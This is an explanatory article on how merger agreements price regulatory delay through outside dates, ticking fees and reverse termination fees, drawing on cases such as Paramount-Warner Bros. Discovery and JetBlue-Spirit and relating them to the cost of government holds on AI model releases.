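# What merger deadlines and break fees show about the cost of regulatory delay, and what that means for holds on AI releases

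## What do merger agreements say about waiting for a regulator?

A merger agreement is the contract in which one company promises to buy another, or two companies promise to combine. Signing binds them to the terms, but a large deal can take another year or more to close, which is when ownership changes hands and the seller gets paid. In the meantime, the companies are mostly waiting for clearance from the antitrust authorities, the agencies that police competition. The contract sets how long this wait may last, what the buyer owes if clearance comes late, and what the buyer owes if it never comes.

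AI developers have started to face *release holds*, periods in which they keep a finished model from general release while a government examines it, whether because of a law, an order or only a request. (The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, is a mild example. It provides for voluntary government access of up to 30 days and rules out mandatory licensing.) It is hard to find out what a hold costs by asking, because developers have reason to overstate the cost, their critics have reason to understate it, and neither has to back the claim with money. Merger agreements may be a better guide because they are a rare case in business where two sides with opposed interests set a price on waiting in writing, and one of them has to pay it. It is harder to tell whether that price measures the cost of delay alone, since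 the risk of refusal, bargaining power and the terms of the buyer's loans also affect it.

### Why there is a gap, and who loses by it

Part of the gap between signing and closing would exist without any regulator. A public company's shareholders have to vote on the sale, and the paperwork for the vote takes weeks. Once they approve, a merger with nothing else in its way typically closes that day or the next, according to Chambers' *Corporate M&A 2026* (2026). Paramount Skydance signed its agreement to buy the media company Warner Bros. Discovery on February 27, 2026, and Warner Bros. Discovery's proxy statement to shareholders (2026) scheduled the vote for April 23. A deal of this size would need roughly those eight weeks anyway, and the rest of the wait is for regulators and courts.

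In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act sets the statutory waiting period. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), both companies file a notice and then wait 30 days, or 15 if the buyer is making a cash offer directly to shareholders. If an agency wants to investigate further, it issues a *second request* for documents and data. The companies then cannot close the deal until they have substantially complied and waited a further period, usually 30 days.

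Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) puts the penalty for closing a merger early at up to $54,540 a day. No exception lets the parties combine part of the business while they wait. Foreign authorities review mergers on their own timelines.

A merger target can lose value while it waits for a regulator, which Collins (2024) calls the "damaged goods" problem in *Unit 7. Allocating Antitrust Risk in Merger Agreements*, a set of course notes from Georgetown University. Key employees leave for other jobs, and the business often lacks direction because its managers don't know who will own it next year. The merger agreement makes this worse, since it normally requires the target to stick to the ordinary course of business, which rules out such things as selling a plant. Customers may also hesitate to sign long contracts with a supplier whose next owner could change the product. If the deal then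 fails and the target goes up for sale again, Collins notes, it typically sells for much less, even after allowing for the damage.

A long review hurts the buyer in different ways. The buyer has to keep its financing available until the review ends. Paramount's financing included a $54.0 billion bridge loan (short-term borrowing that a company expects to replace later), according to TradingView's *Paramount Skydance to Acquire Warner Bros. Discovery for $31 Per Share*. The buyer's managers also have less time for other work, and the gains that justified the price, such as lower costs or a stronger product line, can't start until it controls the target.

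Collins concludes from this that delay usually matters more to the buyer than to the seller. In an all-cash deal that eventually closes, delay costs the target's shareholders only what they could have earned on the cash had it come sooner. The agreement fixes their price at signing. If the target loses its best engineers before closing, the buyer bears that loss, but if the deal collapses, the shareholders bear it because they still own the company. So the seller mainly fears waiting a long time and then not closing.

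### The four terms

Four provisions do most of the work of dividing these losses.

The *efforts clause* is the buyer's promise about how much it will do to win approval, such as selling businesses or going to court. The most common wording, which the Paramount agreement uses, is "reasonable best efforts." Courts have not defined it well, which Collins thinks is usually why parties choose it. Most lawyers think it doesn't require the buyer to sell anything substantial. The strictest version is a "hell or high water" clause, which requires the buyer to accept whatever remedy the agency demands. Clauses that cap what the buyer must give up are much more common. For example, when Kroger tried to buy the grocer Albertsons, it agreed to sell up to 650 stores. *Corporate M and A 2026* (Johnson, Deem and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges have been reluctant to make buyers accept divestitures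 they considered commercially unacceptable unless the contract had hell-or-high-water language. Even that language binds only the buyer, and the agency can still reject any remedy.

The *outside date* is the date after which either party may end the agreement if the deal has not closed. Lawyers also call it the end date, the long-stop date or the drop-dead date. If neither party ends the agreement, it stays in force past that date. Most agreements allow extensions. Some are automatic when only antitrust clearance is missing, others need one side to ask, and a few make the buyer pay for the extra time.

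Proskauer's *When Mergers Go Bad*, a law firm's guide to failed deals, describes a merger agreement that ended because the buyer missed a formality. Vintage Capital had agreed to buy the rent-to-own chain Rent-A-Center and could have extended the outside date of December 17, 2018 by three months with a written notice. The FTC had not finished its review, but Vintage sent no notice. The day after the outside date, Rent-A-Center ended the agreement and demanded a $126.5 million fee. The court found that Vintage "simply forgot" and upheld the termination. The two sides dropped the case before the judge ruled on the fee.

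A later outside date can help or hurt the target. It leaves time to fight the agency in court, and a promise to litigate means little if the contract can expire before the court rules. But it gives the target's staff more time to leave. Collins adds that a buyer may gain from a long wait if it competes with the target and privately expects to lose, because the wait weakens its rival.

A *ticking fee* is an extra amount the buyer owes the target's shareholders for each period the deal stays open past a set date. Paramount's is $0.00277778 per share for every day after September 30, 2026, or about $7 million a day across some 2.5 billion shares. This fee is added to the purchase price, so shareholders collect it only if the deal closes. By contrast, when JetBlue tried to buy Spirit Airlines, it agreed to pay Spirit's shareholders $0.10 a share each month until the deal closed or was terminated.

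The *antitrust reverse termination fee*, or reverse fee, is a sum the buyer pays to the target company, not its shareholders, if the deal ends because antitrust approval was refused or did not arrive in time. It is called "reverse" because in the older kind of break fee, the target pays the buyer. The terms of Amazon's abandoned purchase of the robot maker iRobot, which CapEdge reproduces, are typical in form. Amazon owed $94 million if a final antitrust order prohibited the deal, or if either side ended the agreement at the outside date when only certain antitrust conditions remained unmet.

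### An invented $10 billion deal

Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $100 a share in cash for a company with 100 million shares, or $10 billion. The outside date is 12 months after signing, as is usual for public companies, with two automatic three-month extensions if only antitrust clearance is missing, so the last possible date is month 18. From month 12, a ticking fee of $0.25 a share, or $25 million, accrues each month. That is close to Paramount's rate in proportion to the price, and as in Paramount's deal, the buyer pays it only if the deal closes. The reverse fee is 5% of the price, or $500 million, close to the mean of 5.1% that Collins found across 171 deals with such fees signed between 2005 and 2020.

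| What happens | What the buyer pays | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| The deal closes in month 8 | $10 billion | The target's shareholders |
| The deal closes in month 16 | $10.1 billion, including four months of ticking fee | The target's shareholders |
| A final court order blocks it in month 14 | $500 million | The target company |
| The review is still open at month 18 and one side ends the agreement | $500 million | The target company |

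In the month 8 case, the shareholders get nothing extra for waiting, although eight months at the contract's own ticking rate would come to $200 million. They accepted $100 a share knowing that a review was likely. Any compensation for the wait is included in that $100, and outsiders can't tell how much it is. A ticking fee that starts at month 12 shows the price of waiting only for the thirteenth month and later.

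A deal that closes in month 16 needs both extensions, the first to month 15 and the second to month 18. If the extensions had been optional and neither side had asked for one, the target could have ended the agreement after month 12 and collected $500 million. Rent-A-Center tried to end its own merger and collect a fee this way. The efforts clause can also affect how long clearance takes. A buyer that must offer to sell overlapping businesses might get clearance in month 8, while a buyer with a weaker obligation might still be arguing for it in month 16.

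If the court blocks the deal, the shareholders receive neither the price nor the ticking fee, even though the wait ran two months past month 12. They keep their shares in a company that has gained a $500 million break fee, before tax, after more than a year of uncertainty. The buyer has also paid its bankers and lawyers, and it may owe more than the break fee if it broke its promises. Proskauer reports that the agreement between the health insurers Anthem and Cigna made the fee Cigna's sole remedy unless Anthem wilfully breached its obligations. After a court blocked that merger in 2017, Cigna sued for the $1.85 billion fee and $13 billion in damages.

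### Known delay, unknown delay and refusal

In the last two rows of the table, the fee is the same whether a court has refused the deal or the deadline has passed without anyone refusing it. To use these contracts as evidence about delay, one has to separate three things that a regulator can impose.

The simplest delay is one of known length, such as the first 30 days under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, at least until a second request arrives. The parties can schedule around it and allow for it in the price, so they have little need for a special clause.

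The second request starts a delay of unknown length. How long it lasts depends on how fast the companies produce documents, how long the agency takes to consider them, and any timing agreement, in which the companies promise to notify the agency before they close. The ticking fee and the extensions apply mainly to this kind of delay. An unknown delay also causes problems that a known delay of the same length would not, since the buyer must keep money ready without knowing the closing date and the target can't tell its staff when the uncertainty will end.

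Refusal is different from delay, and in the United States an agency cannot impose it alone. As Chambers explains, once the waiting period is over, the agencies need a preliminary injunction from a federal court even to delay closing, and the Department of Justice needs a final injunction to block a deal outright. Refusal can also be partial. Collins (2025), in *Reading Guidance*, counts the cost of a "fix" as a separate risk, because a buyer may win clearance only by selling the businesses that made the deal worth doing. The reverse fee and the efforts clause are aimed at refusal, but a delay of unknown length can have the same result. If it lasts past the outside date, the deal fails and the buyer pays the fee as if the regulator had refused.

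A release hold could take any of these forms, and one can turn into another, as happened to Paramount. Its statutory waiting period ended on February 19, 2026, eight days before it signed with Warner Bros. Discovery, and Paramount announced that no statutory impediment to closing remained in the US. Bloomberg Law's *Paramount Says Regulatory Waiting Period for Warner Bid Ends* (2026) cautioned that expiry does not mean regulators approve, and that the Department of Justice has sued after the deadline before. This time states challenged the deal. The filings that Collins (2026) collects in *Merger Antitrust Law (2026)* include a temporary restraining order of July 20, 2026, in a case brought by California. The companies then agreed not to close before a court ruling or June 1, 2027, according to ModernAction's *Paramount agreed to pause the Warner Bros. Discovery merger*, which puts the possible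 cost to Paramount at $1.7 billion in fees. That equals the ticking fee for the 244 days from October 1 to June 1, which Paramount will owe only if the deal closes. If the deal fails on antitrust grounds, Paramount could instead owe the $7 billion reverse fee.

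## How long do merging firms agree to wait, and what happens when the date arrives?

To set an outside date, lawyers first estimate how long the slowest required approval will take. They add time for a court fight if the companies want that option, then divide the total between a fixed date and extensions.

Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026), a quarterly report from a law firm that has timed merger investigations since 2011, puts the time US agencies need to finish a serious investigation at about 10 months. It advises companies that want to be able to fight an adverse decision to add another 6 to 12 months, for a total of 16 to 22. Recent cases fit within that extra time. Courts decided two of the merger challenges filed in 2025, one after 157 days and the other after 250, according to Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review* (2026). Since 2015, the average time from complaint to decision has been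 190 days for FTC cases and 251 for Department of Justice cases.

Merger reviews in Europe can take longer even without a lawsuit. Dechert advises companies to allow 11 to 12 months if they expect the European Commission to clear the deal in the first phase of its review in return for concessions. Sometimes the Commission also requires the buyer of a divested business to get its approval before the main deal can close. Between 2019 and 2025, this approval added 5.3 months on average, so a deal of this kind could need 17 months.

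A later deadline makes a deal more likely to close, but it also binds both sides for longer. If a cautious lawyer set the deadline two years out, the buyer would have to keep working for approval even if the target's business got somewhat worse, and the target would be stuck with the price it accepted at signing even if its business got better.

### How long reviews take

Dechert counts what it calls significant investigations and measures each from the announcement of the deal to the end of the agency's investigation, excluding any later time in court. Companies usually announce a deal within a day or so of signing, so these figures can be compared with the time from signing to the outside date. The 16 US investigations that ended in 2025 produced eight settlements, five lawsuits, two closing statements (in which an agency explains why it is letting a deal proceed) and one abandoned deal.

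*Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026), from another law firm, Akin Gump, uses a wider count that covers every second request the agencies or the companies have disclosed, including those in investigations that ended without any agency statement.

| US investigations | Cases | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Ended in 2025 (Dechert) | 16 | 12.3 months |
| Ended January to June 2026 (Dechert) | 9 | 9.9 months |
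| Ended April to June 2026 only (Dechert) | 5 | 9.2 months |
| Ended January to June 2026, wider count (Akin Gump) | 16 | 9.1 months |

Reviews have become faster, though probably by less than the averages suggest. Dechert's median fell from 11.6 months in 2025 to 10.8 in the first half of 2026. One investigation, into Safran's purchase of a business from RTX, ran for more than 23 months and raised the 2025 average by about 0.7 months. Most of the 2025 cases had also started under the previous administration. For deals announced in 2025, Dechert's average is 9.8 months across 12 finished investigations, but that excludes any slower investigations still open in the summer of 2026.

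Akin Gump's wider count suggests that publicized investigations last longer than the rest. In the first half of 2026, investigations that ended with an agency statement took 9.9 months on average, the same as in Dechert's data, while those that ended without one took 8.2 months. Those without a statement made up 61% of the second requests that Akin Gump saw end in 2025.

Both firms stop counting when the federal agency finishes, but legal challenges may continue after that. The Department of Justice, for example, took eight months to review Paramount's deal, and that figure excludes the states' lawsuit.

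Ordinary mergers close much faster. McKinsey's *Decoding deal delays* puts the median time to close across all deals at about 6.4 months in 2024, a quarter longer than in 2005. The share of deals that took more than a year nearly tripled over the same period.

### How long companies allow

The best count of outside dates is from October 2021, when Bloomberg Law's *As Reviews Stretch, M&A Deals Keep Shorter Deadlines* (2021) looked at 81 pending deals of at least $1 billion that companies had signed that year. The agreements allowed an average of 278 days, or about nine months. In 55 of them, the initial date was nine months or less from signing. Only four allowed more than a year, although an in-depth US review took about 12 months at the time.

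Bloomberg Law suggested that the companies either didn't expect serious trouble or were prepared to abandon or renegotiate the deal if they ran into it. That optimism was probably reasonable for most of them. Nearly every merger agreement has an outside date, but most deals never draw an in-depth review, and the 12-month average covers only those that do. In the European Union, Dechert counted 11 significant investigations in 2025 against 384 filings. Extensions close some of the remaining gap. Of the 81 agreements, 39 had set extension periods, typically of three months. Nine months plus three is just long enough for an average in-depth review, but leaves no time for a trial.

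Newer figures are incomplete. Mondaq's *Merger control reviews speed up at least for straightforward cases* reports that the average outside date in private deals analysed by the law firm A&O Shearman rose from six months to seven in 2024, partly because of regulatory uncertainty. Bloomberg Law's figures cover a different set of deals, so the lower number doesn't mean that large companies have shortened their deadlines since 2021. When two direct competitors merge and their lawyers expect trouble with regulators, the contract may allow much more time. Alcon and LENSAR, which both make lasers for cataract surgery, gave themselves 13 months, with a possible extension to 16.

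In a deal like that, the outside date is decent evidence of how much delay both sides planned for, but not of what a day of delay would cost them. A company might accept 16 months because waiting costs it little, or because waiting is expensive but losing the deal would be worse.

### The date as an option

At the outside date, each side gains the right to leave the deal. It can use that right at once, keep it for later, or give it up in return for better terms. In *Vintage Rodeo Parent, LLC v. Rent-A-Center, Inc*, the judge, Glasscock (2019), described the choices under the companies' merger agreement. Either company could extend the date by sending a notice, and one company's notice bound both. If neither sent one, each had to carry on knowing that the other could cancel at any moment.

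Whether a target should leave depends on more than the delay. Take the invented deal from the previous section, with a price of $100 a share and a reverse fee worth $5 a share, and ignore the ticking fee. The last outside date has come and the review is still open. Without the deal, the target's shares would be worth *S*. If the target leaves now, its shareholders have *S* + 5. If it waits, they get $100 with probability *p*, and otherwise they end up with *S* + 5 anyway. Waiting also costs them *c* a share in lost staff, lost customers and lost time. It is worth waiting if

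*p* × (95 − *S*) > *c*

Suppose the target would be worth $80 a share on its own and the deal has an even chance of clearance. Waiting is then worth $7.50 a share, so the target should stay unless the extra months would cost it more than that. But if its business has improved and it would be worth $96 a share on its own, it should leave even if clearance is certain and waiting costs nothing. The buyer makes a similar comparison. It owes the $5 fee whether it leaves now or the deal fails later, so it may be rational for it to continue with a purchase that has become worth slightly less than the price.

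A deal can therefore still be worth a lot when it reaches its outside date. An outsider who sees the target leave learns only that *c* was larger than *p* × (95 − *S*). The outsider can't estimate the cost of waiting from that without also knowing the odds of clearance (*p*) and what the company is worth alone (*S*).

### Rent-A-Center leaves because business is good

Vintage Capital had agreed in June 2018 to pay $15 a share for Rent-A-Center, 47% more than the share price just before the company announced that it was exploring its options. The $126.5 million reverse fee, which Glasscock called "enormous," was 15.75% of the equity value, or about $2.36 a share. By the arithmetic above, and assuming the fee was payable in full, Rent-A-Center would do better to leave than to close once it was worth more than about $12.64 a share on its own, even if clearance was certain. It had traded at about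 $10.20 before the sale process.

The FTC's review was slow but had not gone badly. The agency issued a second request in September, and in October the companies promised not to close until 45 days after they certified that they had complied with it. That pushed the likely end of the review to late January 2019, past the outside date of December 17. Vintage owned a competing chain, Buddy's, and had promised to sell it if necessary. On the day of the deadline, the companies' lawyers were hopeful that Vintage would not have to sell the whole chain.

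Rent-A-Center's own performance had since improved. Its board reviewed the results at meetings on December 5 and 6 and decided to leave the deal if Vintage did not extend the deadline. The lawyers told the board that Vintage probably would. Meanwhile, the company kept working for approval, as the contract required, but did not tell Vintage about the decision.

After Vintage sent no notice and Rent-A-Center ended the deal, Vintage argued that it hadn't needed to send one because everyone was obviously planning for a 2019 closing. The timing agreement with the FTC put the closing after the outside date, and Rent-A-Center's own financial model assumed a closing on January 31. Glasscock rejected this argument. He reasoned that both companies had to plan for the months after the outside date because either could have extended it, and that expecting to close in January did not commit them to stay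 in the deal until March. He noted that the parties could have written an automatic extension into the contract but had not. He also found that Rent-A-Center's silence did not break its promise to work for the merger, because it had no reason to think that Vintage misunderstood its rights.

The outcome is poor evidence that delay is expensive. Rent-A-Center's business recovered during the months of waiting, and the outside date let it keep the gain by leaving the merger. If the contract had extended that date automatically, Rent-A-Center could not have left in December after a review of the same length.

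### Alcon and LENSAR stop before the date

Alcon agreed in March 2025 to buy LENSAR for up to about $430 million. Alcon's law firm on the deal, Norton Rose Fulbright, announced an expected closing in mid-to-late 2025. The FTC made its second request on May 21, and by November LENSAR expected to close in the first quarter of 2026, according to MLex's *Alcon Research-LENSAR merger expected to close Q1 2026* (2025). The two companies called off the deal on March 16, 2026, almost 12 months after signing. The outside date was more than five weeks away, on April 23, and the contract allowed an extension to July 23.

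Eyewire News' *Alcon and Lensar Agree to Terminate Merger Agreement* quotes a LENSAR statement that approval was unlikely by either date. The court statistics support this. If the FTC had sued on March 16 and the case had taken the average 190 days, a decision would have come in late September. Even a case as quick as the 157-day one from 2025 would have run until August 20. The companies had planned for a long review, but not for a trial after it.

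The companies could still have agreed on a later date, and the reasons they didn't are in dispute. Alcon's chief executive, David Endicott, said that the delay and its costs had "rendered the transaction unattractive to pursue further," given the FTC's opposition. Daniel Guarnera, who directs the FTC's Bureau of Competition, said that the evidence of harm to consumers was so substantial that the companies gave up rather than risk facing the agency in court. Each had an interest in his version, and the two explanations are hard to separate. The FTC's opposition meant a lawsuit that would run past the contract's deadline, and the extra wait was worthwhile only if Alcon thought it would win.

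LENSAR kept a $10 million deposit when its merger failed, a bit over 2% of the maximum price, but that amount doesn't measure what the delay cost. The companies had set it in the merger agreement a year earlier, when they still expected to close in 2025. In its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), LENSAR warned investors that the deposit might not cover its professional fees and other costs from the failed deal. It also listed distracted managers and the risk of losing staff, customers and suppliers, without putting a figure on any of them.

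In two of the three mergers that companies abandoned in the United States in 2025, the buyer said it was leaving because the review had not finished by the deadline, according to A&O Shearman's *Fast or slow lane?*. The fashion groups Tapestry and Capri also cited their merger deadline when they gave up in 2024, although a federal court had already ruled against them, as Mondaq notes. The deadline may not be the real reason in such cases, because a buyer that no longer wants a deal, or expects to lose in court, can cite it without admitting either.

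### UnitedHealth pays for more time

If both companies want to continue, they can agree on a later date. The miners Anglo American and MMG extended their deadline by seven months because of the EU's review, A&O Shearman reports. If one company wants the deal more than the other, it may have to pay for the extension.

UnitedHealth Group, a health insurer, agreed in January 2021 to buy the health technology company Change Healthcare for $25.75 a share in cash. The agreement had no reverse fee, according to ION Analytics' *Healthcare reverse breakup fees reflect higher US antitrust risk* (2023). In December 2021, with the Department of Justice still investigating, UnitedHealth used its right under the contract to move the outside date to April 5, 2022 on its own, as Change Healthcare told investors. The department sued in February 2022. The trial was due to begin on August 1, almost four months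 after the outside date, so UnitedHealth could no longer be sure of reaching it without Change's cooperation.

On April 4, 2022, the day before the deadline, UnitedHealth and Change waived their rights to terminate the merger. The waiver would last until December 31 or the tenth business day after a final court order blocking the merger, whichever came first. UnitedHealth promised to pay Change $650 million if the court's decision stopped the merger, as UnitedHealth Group's *Change Healthcare and Optum Extend Merger Agreement* (2022) announced. ION Analytics puts that fee at 4.8% of the deal's value.

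Change also got permission to pay its shareholders a special dividend of up to $2.00 a share, which it expected to pay around closing. The money would come from a company UnitedHealth was about to own, so the dividend in effect raised the price by almost 8%. It came to about $626 million, based on the 313 million shares Change reported at the end of March 2022. UnitedHealth would therefore pay roughly the same amount for the extension whether it won or lost the case.

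That sum comes to about $2.3 million a day over the 270 days from April 5 to December 31, but neither payment grew with the length of the wait. The court did not block the merger, and the deal closed on October 3, after 181 days, according to Change Healthcare (2022). Shareholders received the full $2.00, the same as if they had waited until December. Over those 181 days, the sum comes to about $3.5 million a day.

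The size of the payments also depended heavily on Change's bargaining position. Under the original terms, it would have received no reverse fee after a defeat in court, and it was a day away from being able to leave the deal. UnitedHealth would have owed the $650 million if the merger was blocked, but not merely because December 31 arrived with the case undecided. The $2.00 dividend is closer to a payment for waiting, but it also paid for Change's agreement not to walk away, and the contract doesn't divide the money between the two.

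## What does a ticking fee say a month of delay is worth?

UnitedHealth paid for its extra time in lump sums, so what it paid per day depended on how fast the court worked. A buyer that agrees to a ticking fee sets the price of each day in advance. To compare fees across deals of different sizes, it helps to convert each one into a yearly percentage of the purchase price:

annual rate = (fee per share ÷ offer price) × periods per year

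If a buyer offers $50 a share and adds $0.50 for each quarter of delay, the rate is (0.50 ÷ 50) × 4, or 4% a year. This is simple interest, because the seller's shareholders earn nothing on the fees before they are paid. The formula also assumes a constant fee, but some buyers agree to one that rises over time, as the investment firm Standard General did when it tried to buy the broadcaster Tegna.

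### Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery

In early February 2026, Warner Bros. Discovery had a signed agreement to sell its studio and streaming business to Netflix, and Paramount was trying to buy the whole company instead. On February 10, Paramount kept its offer at $30 a share but added a ticking fee of $0.25 for every quarter its deal stayed open after December 31, 2026. That is (0.25 ÷ 30) × 4, or 3.3% a year. TheWrap's *Paramount Sweetens Warner Bros. Discovery Bid* puts the cost at about $650 million a quarter. (This implies 2.6 billion shares, a little more than the 2.48 billion then outstanding, presumably because stock awards to employees count as well.)

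Paramount won after raising its price to $31 a share. In the agreement it signed on February 27, the fee starts three months earlier, after September 30, 2026. The fee builds up daily through the day of closing, so Paramount would not owe a whole quarter's fee on October 1. News reports gave the amount as $0.25 a quarter, and the proxy statement from Warner Bros. Discovery limits it to $0.25 for every 90 days. The rate is still 3.3% a year on a price of $31. A 30-day month of delay costs about 8.3 cents a share, which is 0.27% of the price, or roughly $210 million for the whole company.

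Moving the fee's start date helped Warner's shareholders more than a small change in the rate would have. If the deal had closed in 2027, they would have collected the fee for 92 more days than under the February offer, or about $640 million more.

For a while, the states' lawsuit made a 2027 closing look likely. Waiting until June 1 would have cost Paramount $1.7 billion, or 68 cents a share. In August, Fuster (2026) wrote in *Paramount Outlines How It Will Pay $1 Billion-Plus in Fees* that the company would have to pay at least $1.2 billion, since the trial would run through mid-March. That was too strong, because Paramount would have owed no ticking fee if the states had won, and a settlement could have stopped the fee from growing at any time.

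The states and the Writers Guild of America, a union that had filed its own suit, settled their lawsuits on September 21, nine days before the end of the free period (Grantham-Philips and Sisak, *States settle lawsuit over Paramount-Warner merger, clearing key hurdle*, 2026). The deal closed on October 6 (Manfredi, *Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery's $110 Billion Merger Closes*, 2026). Under the formula in the proxy statement, Paramount owed six days of fees, or 1.7 cents a share, for a total of about $42 million.

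The table shows how much someone with 1,000 Warner shares would have received on top of the $31,000 offered for them, for different closing dates. The last column spreads the fee over the whole wait since signing.

| Closing date | Days of fee | Fee on 1,000 shares | Yearly rate since signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2026 | 0 | $0 | 0% |
| October 6, 2026 (actual) | 6 | $17 | 0.1% |
| December 31, 2026 | 92 | $256 | 1.0% |
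| June 1, 2027 | 244 | $678 | 1.7% |

Even if the deal had closed on the latest date, shareholders would have earned an average of only about half the contractual rate over the whole wait, because no fee accrued for the first 215 days.

Paramount had agreed to pay far more if regulators blocked the deal than if they delayed it. The reverse fee it would have owed Warner for a blocked deal was $7 billion, Bloomberg Government reported, up from $5.8 billion in the February offer. At $650 million a quarter, the ticking fee owed to Warner's shareholders would have taken almost 11 quarters, or about 2.7 years, to reach that amount.

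### JetBlue and Spirit

JetBlue's 2022 agreement to buy Spirit Airlines looks slightly more generous to the seller. JetBlue offered $33.50 a share, with $2.50 of it due as soon as Spirit's shareholders approved the deal, plus a ticking fee of $0.10 a share each month from January 2023. The fee comes to 3.6% of the offer price a year (0.10 ÷ 33.50 × 12). Fortune (2022) reported that the airlines expected to close no later than the first half of 2024.

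Most of the monthly money was an advance on the purchase price, though. JetBlue and Spirit called it a ticking fee in their press release, but Leblang, Kliegman and Elliott (2022), in *JetBlue-Spirit Deal Includes Pre-Closing Cash*, point out that the term doesn't appear in the merger agreement, and they treat the money as a prepayment. JetBlue could subtract the $2.50 and the first $1.15 of the monthly payments from what it owed at closing. If the deal had closed in the autumn of 2023, Spirit's shareholders would have received $33.50 in total, the same as with no monthly payments, but they would have had some of it sooner.

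The payments began to raise the total price only around the end of 2023. Shareholders would have received $33.65 a share if the deal had closed on February 15, 2024, and $34.15 if it had closed in July 2024, the latest the agreement allowed.

Shareholders could keep the prepayments if the deal failed, but JetBlue could subtract them from its reverse fee, so the advantage over Paramount's terms is smaller than it looks. According to Leblang and colleagues, if antitrust objections stopped the deal, JetBlue owed $70 million to Spirit and $400 million to Spirit's shareholders, less whatever it had already prepaid them. The $1.15 cap seems to come from the same arithmetic, since adding it to the $2.50 gives $3.65 a share, or about $400 million across roughly 110 million shares.

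So until the end of 2023, the length of the review hardly affected the total shareholders would get, which was $33.50 a share if the deal closed and about $3.65 if it failed on antitrust grounds. The early payments were worth the interest shareholders could earn on them, plus some protection in case the deal collapsed for another reason and JetBlue owed no reverse fee.

A federal judge blocked the merger in January 2024, and the airlines ended their agreement that March. By then JetBlue had made 14 monthly payments totaling $1.40 a share, on top of the $2.50, for a total of $3.90 a share, or more than $400 million. If the court had blocked the deal a year earlier, shareholders would have received only $0.25 a share less, a difference of less than $30 million.

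### How the rates compare with interest

When Paramount made its offer in February 2026, one-year US Treasury securities yielded roughly 3.5%, slightly more than the 3.3% Paramount promised to pay for delay. When JetBlue signed in July 2022, they yielded about 3%, less than the 3.6% JetBlue promised. But yields rose to around 5% for much of 2023, while JetBlue's monthly payment stayed at ten cents.

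Both fees were therefore close to what shareholders could have earned by lending the same money to the government. At 3.5%, the $31,000 in the table would have earned about $725 over the 244 days to June 1, compared with a fee of $678. A fee at this level compensates shareholders for getting their cash late, but not for the risk that the deal collapses. It also doesn't cover damage to the target's business, which the buyer bears if a cash deal closes.

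UnitedHealth paid much more for extra time. The special dividend for Change Healthcare's shareholders works out at 10.5% of the price a year if spread over the longest possible extension, though part of it paid for Change's agreement not to abandon the deal. Warner's shareholders had no such leverage over Paramount in the autumn of 2026 because they had agreed to the daily fee before anyone knew how long the review would take.

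In August 2026, Paramount asked the court to make the states and the Writers Guild post a $1.88 billion bond, which would compensate it if it had to wait for a trial and then won. Outlook Business breaks the sum into $1.7 billion of ticking fees through June 1 and $190 million of financing costs. According to Fuster, the financing costs included $8 million to $9 million a month on the bridge loan, plus a commitment fee due in June. Each month of delay would therefore have cost Paramount more than 20 times as much in ticking fees as in bridge loan charges.

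Paramount (2026) argued that its opponents never disputed these figures. They objected to who should pay, replying that Paramount had taken on the fee voluntarily and now wanted to pass it to someone else (Manfredi, *State AGs, WGA Ask Court to Deny Paramount's $1.9 Billion Bond Request*, 2026).

Suppose Paramount had paid the full $1.7 billion ticking fee. It would also have kept the purchase price, about $81 billion, for eight months longer. At 3.5% interest, that is worth about $1.9 billion, which is more than the fee. The saving could have been larger, since Paramount planned to borrow much of the money, and companies borrow at higher rates than the government does. Warner's profits from those months would also have stayed in the company, which Paramount was about to own. A ticking fee mostly transfers the interest a buyer gains by paying late to the shareholders who are waiting. It is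 a real expense for the buyer, but it isn't evidence that the delay destroyed anything of value.

Other possible losses from the delay are harder to count. In a statement in Broadcast's *Legal push from US studio seeks to cover financial harm of delay*, Paramount said that, in addition to the ticking fee and financing costs, the delay kept the two companies from integrating and the combined company from investing more in content. It also left employees of both companies facing uncertainty, Paramount said. Paramount left these losses out of the bond request, which covered only the costs it could calculate directly from its contracts.

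Hardart (2026), in *Why Paramount might win its case and still run out of time*, thinks the uncounted losses could be larger. A New York University professor and former Warner Bros. executive, he argues that rivals keep launching products and hiring talent while merging companies wait, and that in this case the cable channels meant to help repay the debt were losing subscribers every month.

His main example is AT&T's purchase of Time Warner. The companies announced the deal in October 2016 and, after a fight with the Justice Department, closed it in June 2018. During that wait, Disney agreed to buy most of 21st Century Fox. Disney launched its streaming service, Disney+, in November 2019, and AT&T's HBO Max followed in May 2020.

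The example shows how a company can fall behind during a review, but it is weak evidence of how far. HBO Max launched almost two years after AT&T closed the deal, so the review can't explain all of its late start. Hardart himself says that the merger had fundamental flaws and that the Justice Department did not cause all of AT&T's problems.

For an AI developer under a release hold, the losses a ticking fee leaves out would matter most. The developer has a finished product that it can't sell, rather than an unpaid purchase price on which to earn interest. A rate of 3% or 4% a year on a company's value is a poor measure of those lost sales.

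### Why a buyer offers the fee anyway

Paramount introduced its ticking fee when it needed a better bid but did not want to raise its price. Goswami (2026), in *Paramount tries to force Warner Bros.′ hand with new ‘ticking fee’*, reports that investors had been expecting an increase. But most of the Ellison family's wealth was in Oracle, whose share price had fallen. Paramount also worried about paying more and then learning that regulators would have blocked Netflix's bid anyway.

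A ticking fee was a cheap way for Paramount to improve its offer. Adding $1 a share to the price would have cost about $2.6 billion, however soon the deal closed. At $0.25 a quarter, the fee would take 360 days to reach $1, and on February 10 it was still almost 11 months from starting to accrue.

In an announcement that TPWW reposted, Paramount also presented the fee as a sign of confidence in "the speed and certainty of regulatory approval." Offering the fee does give the seller some evidence of that confidence, because a more confident bidder expects to pay less. Suppose a bidder sees a one-in-ten chance of closing six months after the fee starts, and otherwise expects to close on time. On Paramount's terms, its expected cost is a tenth of $1.3 billion, or $130 million. A bidder that sees an even chance of the same delay expects to pay $650 million.

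A ticking fee gives the seller evidence of how quickly a bidder expects to close, but not of how likely the bidder thinks approval is, since a bidder that expected a refusal could have promised the same fee and expected to pay little or nothing. A large reverse fee is better evidence that a bidder expects approval.

The fee alone did not win the auction. Less than three weeks later, Paramount raised its price by $1 a share, made the fee start earlier and increased the reverse fee by $1.2 billion. When it announced the agreement, Paramount said it expected to close in the third quarter of 2026. The fee would start the day after that quarter ended, so Paramount would owe nothing if its forecast held.

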